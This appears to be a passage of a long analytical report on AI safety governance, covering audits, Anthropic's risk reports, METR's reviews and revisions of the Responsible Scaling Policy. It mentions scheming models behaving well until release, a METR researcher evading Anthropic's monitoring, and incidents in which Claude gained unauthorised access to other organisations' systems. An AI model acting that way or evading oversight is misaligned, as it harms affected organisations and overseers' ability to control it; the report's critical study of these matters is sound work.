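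Some alignment researchers complain that the field avoids its hardest problem, which is making sure an AI system does what people intend once it is too capable for them to check. Delaney and colleagues explain that ordinary testing may not solve this problem, because a limited set of tests cannot cover every situation and a scheming model could behave well until after its release. Researchers in agent foundations, a line of work long associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), try to define ideas such as agency and optimisation precisely enough that designers could have stronger reasons to trust a system. Silva and Oduro counted 37 papers on agent foundations, or 1.7% of the total.

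Both groups of critics believe that researchers choose problems to suit their methods, and both can cite the same figures, but they disagree about which risk the field is neglecting. Kroll and colleagues would send researchers to hospitals, police forces and offices where people already use AI, while the alignment researchers would have them work on the theory of systems that may not exist yet. With a limited budget, researchers often could not do both.

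It is easier to judge whether a company has drifted than which of these risks matters more, because drift is measured against the company's own stated goal. A company that promises only to keep catastrophic risk low may be wrong to neglect biased medical advice, but it hasn't drifted from that promise. It would have drifted if it had also promised to prevent discrimination, as Cohere and NVIDIA do in their safety frameworks, according to Silva and Oduro. Moving staff away from control or multi-agent safety is more likely to count as drift from a promise about catastrophe, unless the company has good evidence that other work reduces the risk more.

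### When familiar work is the right choice

Researchers who stay with familiar methods can reply that these methods are the most likely to produce something useful in time. Levitt and March agree that specialising helps an organisation when it chooses the procedure with the most potential. The time a new method takes to catch up also matters. In the invented example, it took seven months. If new models would make the new method useless after six, the team would find 54 flaws by switching and 60 by staying, so it should stay.

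MIRI's history supports the reply. The organisation had worked on the hard problem for years and had good reason to persist, but it moved away from agent foundations because, as Delaney and colleagues quote it, it had grown "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results in time.

Skills can also carry over from easier problems to harder ones. One proposed control technique uses a weaker, trusted model to check code written by a stronger model that might be trying to sabotage the code. Delaney and colleagues note that this is technically similar to earlier work in which models helped people evaluate other models. Researchers who had learned to improve human feedback therefore already knew much of what they needed for control research, even though the companies had published no papers on control.

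Skills carry over less well when a method depends on an assumption that will stop being true. Ordinary training on human feedback assumes that people can recognise a good answer. As models take on tasks that people cannot judge, more practice at collecting ratings won't help much. For some researchers, the familiar work led directly to this harder problem. They have tried to prepare for it by having a weak model supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves.

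The reply works better for a single team than for a whole field. Suppose thirty teams are working on one problem, each with an independent 10% chance of solving it. The chance that all thirty fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so a thirty-first team raises the chance of a solution by only about 0.4 percentage points. On an equally important problem that nobody has worked on, a team with a 1% chance of success would add one percentage point. If the thirty teams share methods and so tend to fail together, another team using those methods will probably add even less. Delaney and colleagues similarly argue that governments and charities should fund different "bets" from the companies'.

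Companies can also use binding commitments to push their teams into less familiar work, as Anthropic did with security and jailbreaks. Even without such commitments, if a team expects its skills to carry over to a harder problem, its manager can ask it to name the problem and spend part of each year on a small version of it. The trial has to last long enough for the team to become competent. If the team in the invented example had stopped after three months, it would have learned only that it was better at its old job.

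## How reports and audits come to check paperwork instead of danger

A company might ask an outsider to check whether its safety team has settled into the wrong work without noticing. An outsider with access can inspect the policy, the test log and the signatures, but nobody can directly observe the chance that a model will help to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose an auditor visits a company that tests its models with textbook biology questions. The auditor finds two unsigned test reports, one test that staff ran four days late and an out-of-date copy of the policy. The company fixes these problems and passes its next audit. Its directors feel more confident, but the questions still wouldn't reveal whether a model could coach someone through laboratory work.

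Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, described this pattern in *The Audit Society* (1997). During the 1980s and 1990s, British governments extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. An auditor with no medical training can't tell whether a surgeon operates well, but can check whether the hospital has a system for reviewing its surgeons. Power called this the "control of control". The hospital learns to keep the records auditors ask for, and ministers and patients take comfort from the auditor's approval. That approval is usually a short opinion, so readers can't easily judge how good the audit was.

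Power thought audits could fail in opposite ways. In one, a special office satisfies the auditors while practice differs from policy, a gap Meyer and Rowan described. In the other, which Power called colonisation, the need for records takes over the main work. At an AI company, testers would then choose experiments partly because they are easy to document.

Power argued from British examples and did not measure whether services got better or worse. Kroll and colleagues make a similar criticism of AI, calling the auditing and documentation of models "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". Checking records has some use, since a company with no test log probably isn't running tests, but records become weaker evidence as companies learn what auditors want.

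Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of companies with sound safety programmes pass an audit, but only 30% of companies with hollow ones do. Someone who thought a company equally likely to have either kind should be 76% confident that its programme is sound after it passes. If companies with hollow programmes learn over a few years to keep good records, and 90% of them pass, the same result should leave that person only 51% confident. Records have then improved across the industry, but a clean audit provides almost no evidence about danger.

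### Plans for disasters nobody could manage

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke examined plans for disasters such as large oil spills, nuclear accidents and nuclear war, and called many of them "fantasy documents". These plans contained promises to control events that nobody knew how to control.

Alyeska, the company that ran the oil terminal at Valdez in Alaska, had a plan that covered a spill of 200,000 barrels. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled roughly 260,000. Alyeska's response barge was out of service for repairs, so equipment reached the ship hours later than planned. An auditor could have found the broken barge in advance, but a working barge would not have been enough, because nobody had ever cleaned up most of a spill that size at sea.

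Clarke also studied the evacuation plan for the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island. The county refused to take part, so the electricity company planned to have its own employees direct traffic. The plan depended on residents doing roughly what officials told them. But during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, officials advised about 3,400 pregnant women and young children to leave, and an estimated 144,000 people left. Shoreham never opened commercially, so nobody found out how its plan would have worked.

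Clarke chose plans that looked doubtful, so his cases don't show how common fantasy documents are. He thought planning was more realistic where organisations had experience of the event. AI companies have a lot of experience with users who try to get round a model's safeguards, and can check their plans against thousands of attempts. They have very little experience with a capable model that hides its aims. A company could therefore write a realistic plan for the first danger and a fantasy for the second, in the same document and with equal confidence.

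### What safety audits correct

Drew Rae and David Provan, safety researchers in Australia, offer a useful distinction in *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019). Safety work is whatever an organisation does in the name of safety, such as training, meetings and risk assessments. The safety of work is whether people come to harm when the organisation does its ordinary job. Rae and Provan sort safety work into four kinds:

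- Social safety work expresses a commitment to safety, for example in a speech by a manager.
- Demonstrated safety work shows outsiders that the organisation is safe.
- Administrative safety work keeps the safety system itself running.
- Physical safety work changes the workplace, for example by putting a guard on a machine.

Only physical safety work, such as fitting a guard to a machine, acts on a hazard directly. Other kinds of safety work can prevent harm only by changing what somebody does. Rae and Provan argue that organisations have reasons to continue this other work even if it prevents no harm, because it reassures regulators, customers and their own staff. At an AI company, a risk report is demonstrated safety work, which is meant to show outsiders that the company is safe. The closest equivalent to a machine guard is a filter that stops a model from giving advice on weapons.

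Their paper is conceptual, but *Audit masquerade* (2024), by Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Rae, provides some data. They coded several hundred corrective actions from several dozen safety audits. Corrective actions are worth counting because they show what people were supposed to do differently after the audit. Most dealt with documents and other parts of the management system, and few changed a serious hazard.

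The auditors may have found mostly paperwork to correct because these workplaces already had their serious hazards under control. Companies may also use separate inspections to look for physical dangers. The study shows where the audits directed effort, but it did not measure accidents, so it can't show whether anyone got hurt as a result.

In October 2024, Anthropic reported four lapses it had found when checking how well it followed the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff had finished one round of evaluations three days late. They had replaced some placeholder tasks without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage may have required an update. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to provide the safety margin that the policy required.

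An outsider can learn almost nothing about danger from a three-day delay, while a test that underestimates a model could hide danger. Yet Anthropic responded to three of the four lapses by changing the policy's wording. For the missing techniques, it began to track such gaps systematically. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and it did not fix the margin because its methods could not predict one with confidence. But a reader who saw only that the company had found and resolved four problems would think the tests had improved more than they had.

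### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had either overflowed during refuelling or leaked, and had caught fire on a very hot air duct. Engineers had created the danger in stages. The original 1969 design put a hot duct in a compartment where fuel could collect. In 1979 they added a cooling system that used more hot air, and in 1989 they made in-flight refuelling a permanent feature.

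The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up a safety case for the aircraft with a team at the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. They were supposed to identify every serious hazard, estimate how likely it was and show how it was controlled. The defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

According to Haddon-Cave, BAE left over 40% of the hazards in the Nimrod safety case "open" and over 30% "unclassified". At a meeting in 2004 to hand over the work, BAE's representatives gave the impression that it was finished. The ministry's team did not examine the work properly, and QinetiQ expressed support for it without reading any of BAE's reports. The safety case covered the compartment where the fire probably started. It listed a fuel leak there as improbable, although leaks were a familiar problem on Nimrods.

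The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years. On that assumption, they only had to document that it was safe. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on a Nimrod, but nobody responded to this warning by re-examining the wider risk of fire.

Haddon-Cave believed that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Hindsight makes any danger look more obvious, but this one was a physical arrangement of pipes that an engineer could have inspected. He also blamed years of cost-cutting and reorganisation at the ministry for diverting attention from airworthiness. The pressure to save money helps explain why busy people accepted a document that looked finished.

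The Nimrod's assessors could have inspected the danger, so being unable to inspect it is not the only reason assessors turn to paperwork. Once producing a safety case had become a task with a contract and a deadline, people could complete it without learning much about the aircraft. Rae and Robert Alexander, in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that give people more confidence than the knowledge they produce justifies.

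Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and recommended six features for them:

- Succinct: the case is no longer than it has to be.
- Home-grown: people who operate and maintain the equipment help to write it, instead of leaving it to outside consultants.
- Accessible: the people who need it can find it and use it.
- Proportionate: its authors spend most of their effort on the most serious risks.
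- Easy to understand: its readers don't need special training to follow the argument.
- Document-lite: it doesn't bury the argument in paperwork.

He based these on what had gone wrong and on experience in several industries, not on a comparison of accident rates. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, raised a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She proposed that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. A short, readable risk case could still have this bias.

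### Anthropic's reports on misalignment

AI companies are now writing similar documents. The first large example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts, and its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed.

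By August 2026, Anthropic's risk report had grown to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, notes that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that its classifiers, automated filters that detect dangerous requests and answers, had a gap that nobody noticed for eleven months. It revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An auditor who checked only whether the company had a policy on classifiers would have missed the gap.

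Anthropic's own staff wrote the report, so it meets Haddon-Cave's standard of being home-grown, but it hardly meets his standard of being succinct. It also includes a review by Claude, the company's model, of the misalignment assessment.

METR's October review was more critical than its review of the pilot. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

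The review was fairly light, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. The company redacted nothing, and after hearing its comments METR made only minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

The rest of Anthropic's argument will matter more as models become more capable. The company supports its claim that severe and widespread hidden misalignment is very unlikely with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and tests of those models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each line would fail to reveal a misaligned model 30% of the time. If the failures were independent, all four would fail together about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). If they shared a weakness, such as a model's ability to recognise when people are studying it, they could all fail together up to 30% of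 the time. Adding a fifth line of evidence with the same weakness would lengthen the report without making its conclusion any safer.

METR had found similar faults in earlier reports. In March, METR (2026) criticised some of the reasoning in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and questioned whether the alignment tests were sensitive enough. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

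METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, even after taking into account the corrections Anthropic planned. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Correcting the miscounted survey answer makes the record more accurate, but Anthropic would learn more from a larger survey with better questions, which METR also recommended.

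### How fast AI was speeding up research

Part of the August report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the rate of progress, because models that quickly build better models could improve faster than people can check them.

In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

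METR concluded in November that the August report had understated the acceleration. The public wording may have been literally true, because 1.97 is less than 2, but readers could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic had told readers whether it had crossed a threshold but had given them a poor idea of how close it was.

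The difference between the versions is hard to explain as innocent drift, since people who have drifted should be as confident in private as in public. But Anthropic gave METR the private version, which it probably wouldn't have done if it wanted to conceal it. A simpler explanation is that the authors thought "below the threshold" was the fact that mattered, because the policy was written around the threshold.

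METR's own estimate was uncertain. Most of its team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. By Brinsa's account, they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main benchmark analysis gave about 1.9 times, but the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about task difficulty. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, a figure it called subjective.

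Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, replied that he had reached many of the same conclusions, but that the size of the speed-up was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercial secrets.

Anthropic's formal position also changed within days. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company had told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models, which leaves open whether the July models had met the threshold. The timing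 suggests that METR's report may have had some influence, but Anthropic was already close to the same decision.

Readers now have to trust METR much as they previously had to trust Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis supporting this finding. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Power's complaint about audit opinions applies here, although METR did tell readers where redactions had affected its conclusions.

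### What other companies publish

Anthropic's reports attract the most detailed criticism partly because the company publishes so much of its reasoning. In the August report it described several of its own mistakes, including one in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with disclosing alarming facts that it could have kept to itself. A company that publishes only a few pages of test scores gives reviewers much less to criticise, so the number of known errors is a poor guide to which company is safer.

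Other large developers mostly report on one model at a time, in system cards or similar documents. Google DeepMind, for example, published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro under its safety framework in November 2025. These reports describe test results and safeguards, but a report written for a public release can leave out a more capable model that the company's staff already use. To cover such models, METR (2026) prefers regular assessments of a whole company.

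METR tried that approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information so that it could assess the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. The companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. This is the closest thing to a common standard of evidence across these companies, though it was a pilot and covered a single month.

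Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that most of the companies' current claims are too vague to prove or disprove, so nobody can properly audit them. She also thinks no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She would rather have outsiders produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then check the evaluators' reasoning, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

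METR tried to work this way when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It described its methods but did not release its prompts or code. Cotra, who worked on the investigation, believes that a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. Full publication would be harder for a study of how a company trains its models, because the most informative details may also help competitors.

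### When outsiders look past the report

METR's reviews are clearly better than QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod safety case, because METR read the arguments, rejected important parts of them and told the public. This should reduce false comfort even if it changes nothing inside the company. But improving an argument about danger doesn't reduce the danger itself, and the changes Anthropic planned after METR's review of the February report were to the report.

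Reviewers also depend on documents. METR's October review of misalignment used only Anthropic's internal report. For the November assessment, METR had far more data and could interview staff, but it didn't ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models itself. In both cases, METR could find a weak inference or a missing number much more easily than a danger that nobody at Anthropic had written down.

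Outsiders had a more direct effect when they needed the underlying material, because preparing it led Anthropic's staff to find an incident they had overlooked. In July the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth incident in that set, which dated from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

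METR has also tested Anthropic's monitoring directly. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside the company, acting in place of an AI model, and got past the monitoring with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would almost certainly have noticed the researcher's planning if they had been able to see it. The exercise gave Anthropic specific weaknesses to fix and METR a reason to worry less about current models, and checking whether the company had a monitoring policy would have done neither.

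The companies seem to have changed their main work more often after incidents than after reports. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed part of their training to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents. If that is the usual order, a risk report that rates the danger as low may do little until something has gone wrong.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team will publish its risk assessments. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR has the independence, staff or authority to restrain the company. Even an independent team could spend most of its time commenting on drafts, because each new risk report creates a deadline and each comment produces a visible correction. This would be easier to judge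 if METR and Anthropic published how many hours the team spends reviewing documents and how many it spends trying to make the safeguards fail.

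## How binding commitments steer effort, distort it and are rewritten

An outside evaluator can tell the public that a company's safeguards are weak, but can't make the company hold a model back. The company can try to bind itself by promising to stop at a certain point. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and has since rewritten the policy several times.

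The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about what later models could do. In the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind.

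Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out that version 2.0 widened this exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In return, it would press the US government to regulate. So from October 2024 the promise to pause depended on what competitors did, but this was in a footnote, and many people still thought the promise was firm.

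### What the promise changed inside the company

The fullest inside account comes from Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the writing of version 3.0. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He had reasons to stress the old policy's faults, so the successes he credits to it are somewhat more believable.

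The main success was resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. ASL-3 required strong resistance to jailbreaks that sought help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky says the policy was largely why researchers prioritised building filters against these jailbreaks. The filters needed cooperation from people with other priorities. Engineers had to build them into products and keep them running cheaply. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the cloud companies that sell access to Claude to run the same filters.

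Because the goal was public and the leadership supported it, any team that obstructed it could expect to be challenged. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not otherwise have reached this level of protection, though he is unsure the result was worth the effort. Some other companies have since built similar filters, so Anthropic might eventually have done so without the policy. The promise also did not ensure the filters kept working, since they later had a gap that nobody noticed for eleven months.

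Anthropic also wrote a report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Afterwards, when somebody proposed changing the filters, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. The report seems to have influenced the work, because staff expected to have to justify later changes in light of what they had written.

The effect on security was more mixed. Staff concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's network. A model's weights are a very large file, so these limits make theft slow and easier to notice. Karnofsky considers this focus a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew people away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. In the multitask model, a bonus draws effort away from unmeasured work in the same way, but here the company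 only had to name some measures and leave others out.

Later events fit his worry. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). By the end of November, the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That figure is weak evidence of a backlog of neglected work, because it doesn't separate serious issues from minor ones and a similar search at any large software company would probably find thousands.

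The next level up, ASL-4, had little effect on what staff worked on and didn't create the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3. People understood it to require protection against theft by governments, and Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that calls the highest level of such security "currently not possible". Karnofsky describes staff as having two poor choices: try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

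### Why a costly threshold distorts the judgement of risk

Karnofsky also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not reached the higher thresholds, because a company might have to stop work if it declared that a model had crossed one. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

This pressure can affect decisions even if nobody fakes a test and everyone reads the results honestly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving a dangerous model without extra safeguards would cost a company 100, and that the safeguards cost 5. The company does best to add them once it thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. If it would have to pause instead, at a cost of 60, it does best to wait until the chance is 60%. The same test results can therefore lead to opposite decisions.

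In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, when it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its model was low. Anthropic calls this position a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong argument for safety but did not show that the models were dangerous. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Anthropic was able to take the precaution because ASL-3 was feasible at a reasonable cost. If the precaution had required a level of safeguards that nobody knew how to reach, it could have stopped the company for years.

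### From version 2 to version 3

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The timing of this change is less damning than it seems, even though it came just before the threshold was likely to be crossed. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, and it had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Karnofsky had also been arguing for a new policy since February 2025.

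Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections in the first group, put security against the most capable governments in the second, and dropped the implied promise to pause. Its main reason was that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

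Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second requires strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will probably face at least one close competitor, which would release it from the first promise, and at least one careless competitor, which would release it from the second.

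Karnofsky doubts that others would reciprocate a pause by Anthropic. He thinks some companies not far behind would treat it as an opportunity. If he is right, the promises that depend on competitors will rarely apply.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on but may change. Karnofsky argues that a goal steers effort best when it is ambitious but achievable, as the jailbreak goal turned out to be. He accepts that people may work less hard to meet a target if missing it cannot stop a launch, but he expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to create a good deal of pressure.

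The table sorts the main changes using the changelog that Anthropic attaches to the policy.

| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Time between full rounds of tests rose from three months to six | Anthropic had to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
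| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No implied promise to pause; security against states became a recommendation | Risk reports and the Roadmap |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Ruled out a reading of the AI-research threshold that was easier to meet | None |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust could request outside reviews and had to approve the reviewers |
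| 3.3, May 2026 | A model must replace scarce experts to reach the threshold for novel weapons | The same threshold now covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, where it used to require far worse |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Steady progress does not meet the AI-research threshold; fewer staff must see full reports | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

Most of the provisions that were loosened could have delayed a model or made delay more likely, while the stricter ones mostly concern reports, reviews and arguments. Competitive pressure should produce this pattern, since a company loses much less by writing a report than by releasing a model a month late. The division into looser and stricter is rough, however. Anthropic said that the three-month interval had forced teams to spend time running frequent tests that they could have spent improving them, so the longer interval may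 have led to better tests.

The timing of the change in version 2.2 makes it harder to defend. Some staff had believed that ASL-3 security should stop even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing a model. Anthropic excluded such insiders from the standard in the same month that it activated ASL-3. It explained that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, which was more likely through a jailbreak than through theft. That argument is sensible, but a company that merely wanted to meet its own standard would also have made the change then.

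The AI-research threshold changed most often. In version 3.0, a model met it if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. By version 3.4, one way to meet it was for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Gains compound, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain, doubling the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

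Anthropic added a condition, effective 8 July, that the new pace must also be double the fastest it had seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Suppose AI tools keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed to half its old pace. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, but the threshold is not met because the pace is no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend would probably continue at the same pace, and it wanted the threshold to detect the start of a runaway process. The August risk report assessed models as of a week after the revision took effect, and METR still thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold.

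### What critics say about the lost promise

Some people had taken jobs, or decided how to campaign for AI laws, because they understood that Anthropic would stop at its thresholds. Critics recall employees assuring them that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what, and that he always expected a new kind of policy to change a great deal. Williams and Freund partly agree with the critics that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment, and think it failed to correct that impression. People could also have expected Anthropic to adjust the thresholds without expecting it to remove the consequence of crossing them.

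The critics' deeper complaint is that a promise has value only when the person who made it would rather do something else. If Anthropic's leaders could rewrite the policy once they no longer thought a pause was wise, the company would pause only if they still wanted to. On this view, the policy only stated intentions, and Anthropic should have said so. Karnofsky answers that the policy was not easy to change, because the revision took a year of hard work. That difficulty restrains the company somewhat, but if it were in a hurry it could probably revise the policy faster the second time.

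His own account gives the critics another argument. If the prospect of a pause put pressure on the assessment of risk, commercial interests were already influencing people's judgement. Removing the pause may make the reports more candid, but a report that risk is high protects people only if the company acts on it. The same interests will still influence the decision to go ahead, and fewer rules now constrain them.

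Critics also object that Anthropic now grades itself. Williams and Freund note that it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. One Roadmap goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in the bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* declares the goal complete on 6 October 2026, after the company compared an automated system with several months of bounty results. The goal was concrete and fairly demanding, but Anthropic chose it, designed the comparison and decided that the goal had been met.

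Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They considered three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which Anthropic believed would leave it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they thought best. They had already doubted that the company would pause.

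They also thought that Anthropic had passed over some less burdensome ways to bind itself. It could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or required the board's approval before releasing a model above a set capability level. They argued that if only collective action can solve the problem, the company should campaign harder for regulation. They feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without copying the reports.

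In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement whose signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so distrust of Anthropic is fairly broad, but people with such different views are unlikely to agree on what promise it should have made.

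### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

The filing of 10 November, in which Anthropic said it had met its AI-research threshold, was the third version of its share-sale prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page that the threshold had been met.

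In a system card published the day before the filing, Anthropic said it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the filing, which is based on forecasts and the company's overall pace. But Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

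Anthropic had to change very little as a result. At this threshold the policy calls for ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, systematic tests of Claude's alignment, and better internal searches for jailbreaks. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April and had declared the jailbreak goal complete in October. It must now also get a full outside review of any risk report that covers a model past the threshold if the public version omits important information. According to Karnofsky, the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown if Anthropic had declared the top AI-research threshold crossed.

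Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest once being honest had fewer downsides, and the announcement fits that prediction. Other possible explanations are METR's influence and the legal trouble a company selling shares can face if it misleads investors.

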